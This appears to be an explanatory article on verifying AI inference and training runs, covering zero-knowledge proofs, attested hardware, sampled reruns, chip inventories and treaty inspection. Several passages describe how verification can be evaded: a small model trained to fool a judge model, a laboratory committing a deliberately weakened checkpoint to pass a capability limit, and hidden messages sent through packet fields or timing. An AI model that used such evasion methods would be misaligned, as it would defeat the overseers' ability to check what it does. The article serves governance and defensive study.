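A large automated payment justifies proving the particular request that triggers it. Allen and colleagues also find proofs most compelling when a model's output triggers a valuable transaction and rerunning the model would be too expensive. Random checks are a poor substitute because the penalty would have to be many times the payment to deter cheating. Requiring an attestation as well costs little and could stop a provider from exploiting a bug in the proof checker.

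The parties can also design the payment to suit the proof. If the contract fixes a prompt of under 1,024 tokens and accepts only a one-token answer, "yes" or "no", FlashProve's default proof covers the whole decision. But the model could not reason in text before answering, so it might answer less well. The 18.78-megabyte proof is too large for an Ethereum contract to check, so the parties would have to check it on their own computers before releasing the money.

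For an outside audit, the choice between rerunning requests and proving them depends on whether the auditor may hold the weights. If the auditor has them, rerunning 1% of requests gives much the same assurance as proving that 1%, and raises the cost by 1% instead of 72%. Proofs are worth the extra money if the weights have to stay secret.

A TEE offers a compromise with less overhead. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that uses a TEE to check random blocks of a proprietary model's computation. The machine should be in a building that neither the provider nor the auditor controls, because the provider could otherwise falsify the result and the auditor could try to extract the weights. The same paper presents Tokenprov, which ties the model, the token count and the charge to a single request, so that an audit can also detect overbilling. A provider can implement Tokenprov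 with either proofs or attested hardware.

In a decentralized network, each machine's owner has physical access to it, so the network has to rely mainly on stakes and reruns rather than attestation. Attestation is still worth using where the hardware supports it, because it adds little overhead and stops cheats who lack the skill to attack a chip. When a dispute arises, a proof could replace a committee vote and remove the need for an honest majority. Only disputed requests would need a proof, but the provider would have to serve a model whose computation it can prove.

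Some networks instead use a small model to judge whether each reply looks good enough. Chan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with such a judge. It scored 0.89, against 0.91 for the genuine 70-billion-parameter model, but human evaluators rated the two models 0.52 and 0.88. Adding such a judge to reruns or proofs would create more false alarms and more software to maintain, but would hardly hinder a provider that had trained a substitute model against it.

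## Checking training runs and AI agreements

A laboratory that secretly trains a stronger model than a law or treaty permits could gain a lead worth billions of dollars, and a state could gain a military advantage. By comparison, a provider that swaps Maverick for a smaller model saves a fraction of a cent per request.

The EU's AI Act already applies stricter duties to general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but it relies on developers to report the figure. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* points out that rival companies and governments would have to accept the same limits at the same time, and that no treaty obliges them to. Each would presumably also want evidence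 that the others were complying.

### A suspect with more to gain

Cankaya calls such a party a covert adversary, one that follows the rules only while it expects monitoring to catch violations. All three approaches work less well against such an adversary.

The suspect may own and guard the building that houses the attested chip, and nobody there would stop the suspect from fitting an interposer to the memory bus. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the report of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that attestations from inside an adversary's data centre are probably not enough on their own against a state. A government relying on attestation would also have to trust the chip maker, which may be based in a rival country.

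Checking a training run by repeating it exposes the laboratory's data, code and weights to whoever repeats it. Verde's referee can settle disputes about training only if a client gives the same job to two providers, and a laboratory is unlikely to hand this material to a competitor or a foreign inspector. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep it secret, but they require the most computation.

Deposits are too small to deter cheating for such a large gain. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of nine times the gain. For a gain of $10 billion, that is $90 billion, which no laboratory is likely to lock up in advance. Legal and diplomatic penalties have to replace the deposit. A regulator can fine a laboratory or forbid it to sell a model. Other states can impose sanctions, cut off the supply of chips or abandon their own restraint. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap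 and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed agreements, whose measures include export controls, licences for developers and kill switches for chips.

A penalty may also come too late, because a state that has finished training a forbidden model still has it after sanctions begin. Monitoring therefore has to detect the training run while it is under way.

### What a claim about training has to cover

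In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and a loss function measures how badly it predicted the tokens. A backward pass then calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and a program called the optimizer adjusts the weights. A large run repeats this many times on thousands of GPUs.

A complete claim about a training run includes the starting weights, the data, the procedure, the number of steps, the amount of computing used and the final weights. A false entry for any of these can hide a violation. A laboratory could leave out a banned dataset, omit a later round of training, understate the size of the model, or present a weaker model as the result.

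The auditor of a training run has much less information than a user who checks a reply. The user has the prompt and the answer, but the laboratory keeps almost everything about the run secret, and the auditor cannot tell from the final weights how the laboratory produced them. Each training step also starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small rounding difference early in the run can change everything after it.

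Full proofs of training are far too slow for large models. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image model with ten million parameters. The fine-tuning proofs that Xia and colleagues measured can take four minutes per step. These proofs cover only low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged. At four minutes per step, proving a million steps would take one GPU almost eight years.

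In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed checking samples of a training run instead. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the laboratory would keep a log of each run. Inspectors would examine some of the chips and rerun parts of the logged training to see whether they produced the recorded weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that inspectors could find them. Shavit thought zero-knowledge proofs were too inefficient to verify the training of models with billions of weights. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang dispute this in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), though their design also relies on sampling.

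### Committing to a run while it happens

Before training starts, the laboratory publishes a commitment to its dataset, its starting weights and a secret description of the training procedure. The auditor then picks random records from the dataset. The laboratory trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description. It cannot prepare this step in advance because it doesn't know which records the auditor will pick.

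During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays of intermediate values per layer at every step, and the laboratory publishes the hashes as a chain. The auditor reveals which parts of a segment to check only after signing the end of it, when the laboratory can no longer change it. The laboratory has to store recent weights so that it can repeat a step. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, each copy of the weights takes up 810 gigabytes, so 100 steps need 81 terabytes.

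Since the laboratory produces all these hashes, it could in principle publish a consistent record of a run that never took place. Devices on the cables between servers therefore hash the traffic independently. In the stronger version, the auditor owns these devices. In the weaker one, the laboratory's own network cards do the hashing and attest their firmware, but the laboratory still has physical access to them. Neither version covers traffic between GPUs in the same server.

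To check a step, the auditor names an array and a random set of positions in it. The laboratory repeats the computation and feeds the values to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a system that can prove a program ran correctly. Here the program is a public checker that confirms the values match the published hashes and recomputes only the sampled results.

The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs performed. Systems such as Sable first convert the model to integers, which would not help here because the auditor wants to know what the laboratory ran. The checker splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, then uses whole-number equations to test whether the GPU multiplied, added and rounded correctly. Freivalds' shortcut for checking matrix products fails on floating-point numbers because the two sides of its equation round differently even when the product is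 right.

An auditor who samples 4,605 values has only about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an array in which 1% of the values are wrong, but less than a 0.5% chance of catching one in which one value in a million is wrong. That hardly matters for enforcing a limit on total computing, since a larger model or a longer run would show up throughout the record, but small planted changes could go undetected.

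The laboratory can also commit in advance to a limit on its total computing. Each step's proof then includes a running total, and the laboratory cannot produce a valid proof once the total exceeds the limit. Similar proofs could show that a run used no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flagged less than a given share of the data.

### Which of the figures are measurements

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the whole system. The table separates what they appear to have measured from what they estimate.

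| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time for deterministic execution | 1.6–8.2% | Tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama on eight H100s |
| Extra time for hashing with a simple GPU program | 1.6–3.3% | Apparently measured |
| The same with an optimised program | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Total overhead for a 405-billion-parameter model | 2–10% | Estimate that assumes the optimised program |
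| Equations in the proof of one step of that model | 26 trillion | Calculation from an estimated 90 equations per multiplication and addition |
| Time until a deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Forecast from June 2026 |
| Time until special verification chips are in use | 6–10 years | Forecast from June 2026 |

With the simple hashing program, the total would be about 3% to 12%. This covers only the extra work during training, and the proofs have a separate budget. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with an earlier estimate, which put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the computation of the training itself.

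Those proofs remain expensive. Proving one whole step takes about 7,200 GPU-hours at the assumed speed of a million equations a second per GPU, and costs about $18,000 at $2.50 an hour. A million dollars, 1% of the assumed cost of the run, would pay for about 55 steps. If the laboratory had falsified 1% of its steps, the auditor would have a more than even chance of missing them all. Checking single layers is a better use of the money, because at about $146 each the auditor could check almost 7,000. These checks would almost certainly expose the fraud if it affected every layer of the falsified steps.

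The estimate of 90 equations also assumes that the chip rounds to the nearest value after each addition. To reproduce NVIDIA's results exactly, Cankaya had to model different arithmetic, such as that of the A100, which adds eight products to the running total at once and cuts off the surplus digits. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that every type of GPU currently needs its own hand-built equations, and they list a general solution among 13 open problems.

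The riskiest of these is the backward pass. Nobody has proved one in native floating-point arithmetic for a full language model, and the team's target is a transformer with just a million parameters. If that turned out to be impossible, the team would have to redesign the protocol. Deterministic execution also adds more overhead as texts get longer, from 23% to 82% for the backward pass of attention. When several GPUs share each layer, the available deterministic settings reduce the bandwidth between them by 64% to 89%.

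The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs across several data centres, all of which are common at the frontier, so 36 months looks optimistic for a system that could check a leading laboratory's complete training process. The stronger version also differs less from custom chips than the dates suggest, because it too needs a new device, which must hash 400 gigabits a second and be open to inspection by both sides.

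Faulty hardware would complicate any accusation. The team expects 100 to 1,000 silent computing errors in a run of ten million GPU-hours, and a single error looks the same as a deliberate change. A false alarm between states could do far more harm than one that makes an honest provider lose its deposit.

### Proving what a finished model can do

An auditor may care less about how a laboratory trained a model than about how the model performs. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof for this purpose. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on biomedical text, and the laboratory commits to the weights of a saved checkpoint. The auditor chooses the texts only after this commitment, because a laboratory that knew them beforehand could train the model on them. The laboratory then runs the checkpoint on the texts and proves the resulting score without revealing the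 weights.

Loss is a sensitive measure. Liang and colleagues cite a model whose loss on biomedical text fell from 1.32 to 0.99 after further training in that field, which roughly means that the probability it gave to the correct token rose from 27% to 37%. The auditor can also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people to test for bias, or measure the loss on a single document to look for signs that the model memorised it.

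For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, proving takes a reported 131 seconds on an A100, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes roughly half an hour but is done only once. The 131 seconds is the sum of benchmarks for the main operations, which were run on synthetic numbers and partly interpolated, so a complete proof could take longer.

The time does not depend on the length of the training run because the proof does not cover the backward pass, the optimizer or the training data. The proof therefore cannot be used to check the number of training steps or the amount of compute used. A laboratory could pass with a model it had stolen or trained with ten times the permitted compute.

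Under a rule that limits capability, the laboratory would also have a reason to score badly. It could commit to a deliberately weakened checkpoint and keep the strong one to itself. The proof would still be valid because it covers only the weights the laboratory committed to.

### Computation that nobody declares

None of these methods alone shows that a laboratory has declared all its computation. An attestation covers only the machine queried, a proof covers only the computation in its statement, and a challenger can dispute only a published result. A laboratory could prove every step of a permitted run in one building while training a forbidden model in another. Verifiers therefore also need evidence that no undeclared work took place, a requirement researchers call completeness.

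Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how much computing they use for AI research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check both the reports and the total. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI development depends on such verification, including plans that never mention computing. For example, if a rule required a laboratory to wait before using a new model internally, the laboratory could evade it by running the model on machines that the auditors didn't know about.

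Counting chips is a natural starting point because few companies can make the parts. ASML alone builds the lithography machines for advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three firms make the memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already in circulation are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

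An inventory also limits how much computation could be hidden at a known site. Suppose each of 10,000 H100s performs 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for training. Together they can perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month, roughly the EU's threshold. If proofs and reruns account for 90% of that capacity, the other 10% would need almost ten months to reach the threshold.

Power records help find large sites and check whether reported activity is plausible. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment distinguishes it from other buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites may miss smaller sites. A hidden site just under that size could therefore exceed the EU's training compute threshold in little more than a month. Sensors inside a known data centre can record how power use varies, which may distinguish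 training from inference without exposing the model. These readings are coarse, and a laboratory might disguise one kind of work as the other.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that hashes all network traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Auditors receive only the hashes. They later pick some at random, and the laboratory must supply the original data to a secure facility that reruns the work. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device also rewrites packet fields that the sender can set freely and evens out packet timing, because a laboratory could use either to send hidden messages. Optical splitters let the laboratory see exactly what reaches the auditors.

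Nobody has yet built the proposed device, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of hidden work out of the data centre over the network, but it would not prevent the work itself. Someone would still have to watch the building for secret transmitters and anyone carrying out a disk.

Inspectors can do this, count chips, look for unreported cables and confirm that idle machines are off. As a last resort, they can have a monitored site shut down. Other treaties show how much depends on governments' willingness to use such powers. Nuclear inspectors visit declared sites and take environmental samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand an inspection of a suspected site, but no member has ever done so. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification system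 since it came into force in 1975.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing, because smaller sites are harder to find and could fit in more buildings. Better proofs would not make these sites easier to find.

### How far present systems reach

Anthropic wrote in its announcement of FlashProve that proofs of inference "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". The claim is reasonable for one kind of rule. If an agreement allowed a laboratory to run only approved models, proofs could show, without revealing the weights, that randomly chosen replies came from those models.

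Proving only a sample of requests reduces the computing needed. With FlashProve, proving a request takes 72 times as much computing as serving it, so a laboratory that set aside computing equal to 0.1% of what it uses for serving could prove about one request in 72,000, or almost 14,000 in a billion. If an unapproved model had answered one request in a thousand and each proof covered the whole reply, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of that model's replies.

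But FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens excludes most of the work an auditor would want to check, such as long sessions in which AI agents write research code. The laboratory would also have to use the integer model in its daily work. The proofs do not cover training.

A rule about what computing is used for is even harder to verify. Lifland's example is a cap, perhaps 10%, on the share used for AI research. A proof can show that an approved model wrote a piece of code, but not whether the code is for a customer's website or for training the next model. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that simple totals, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, also reveal too little to rule out covert development.

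*Verification of frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN's scientific advisers, listed the amount, use and location of computing and the origin of training data among the things that could be verified then or in the near future. This was too optimistic about the data for large training runs. A year later, the AViD workshop still treated evidence about training as a direction for future research.

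Some researchers would therefore begin with an agreement that pauses all training and permits only inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that this is probably easier to verify but warns against putting most of the effort into it. Checking training directly would allow some training to continue within agreed limits, an arrangement that more governments and companies might accept.

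Inspectors could partly enforce a pause in AI training by limiting the bandwidth between server racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the links between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones limited to 100 megabytes a second, or even 100 kilobytes. Sending text takes very little bandwidth, but racks that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, sending one full update takes 2.5 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second, almost three hours at 100 megabytes and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes. Training methods that compress updates and exchange them less often would make the limit less effective, and it would not affect clusters that inspectors had not found.
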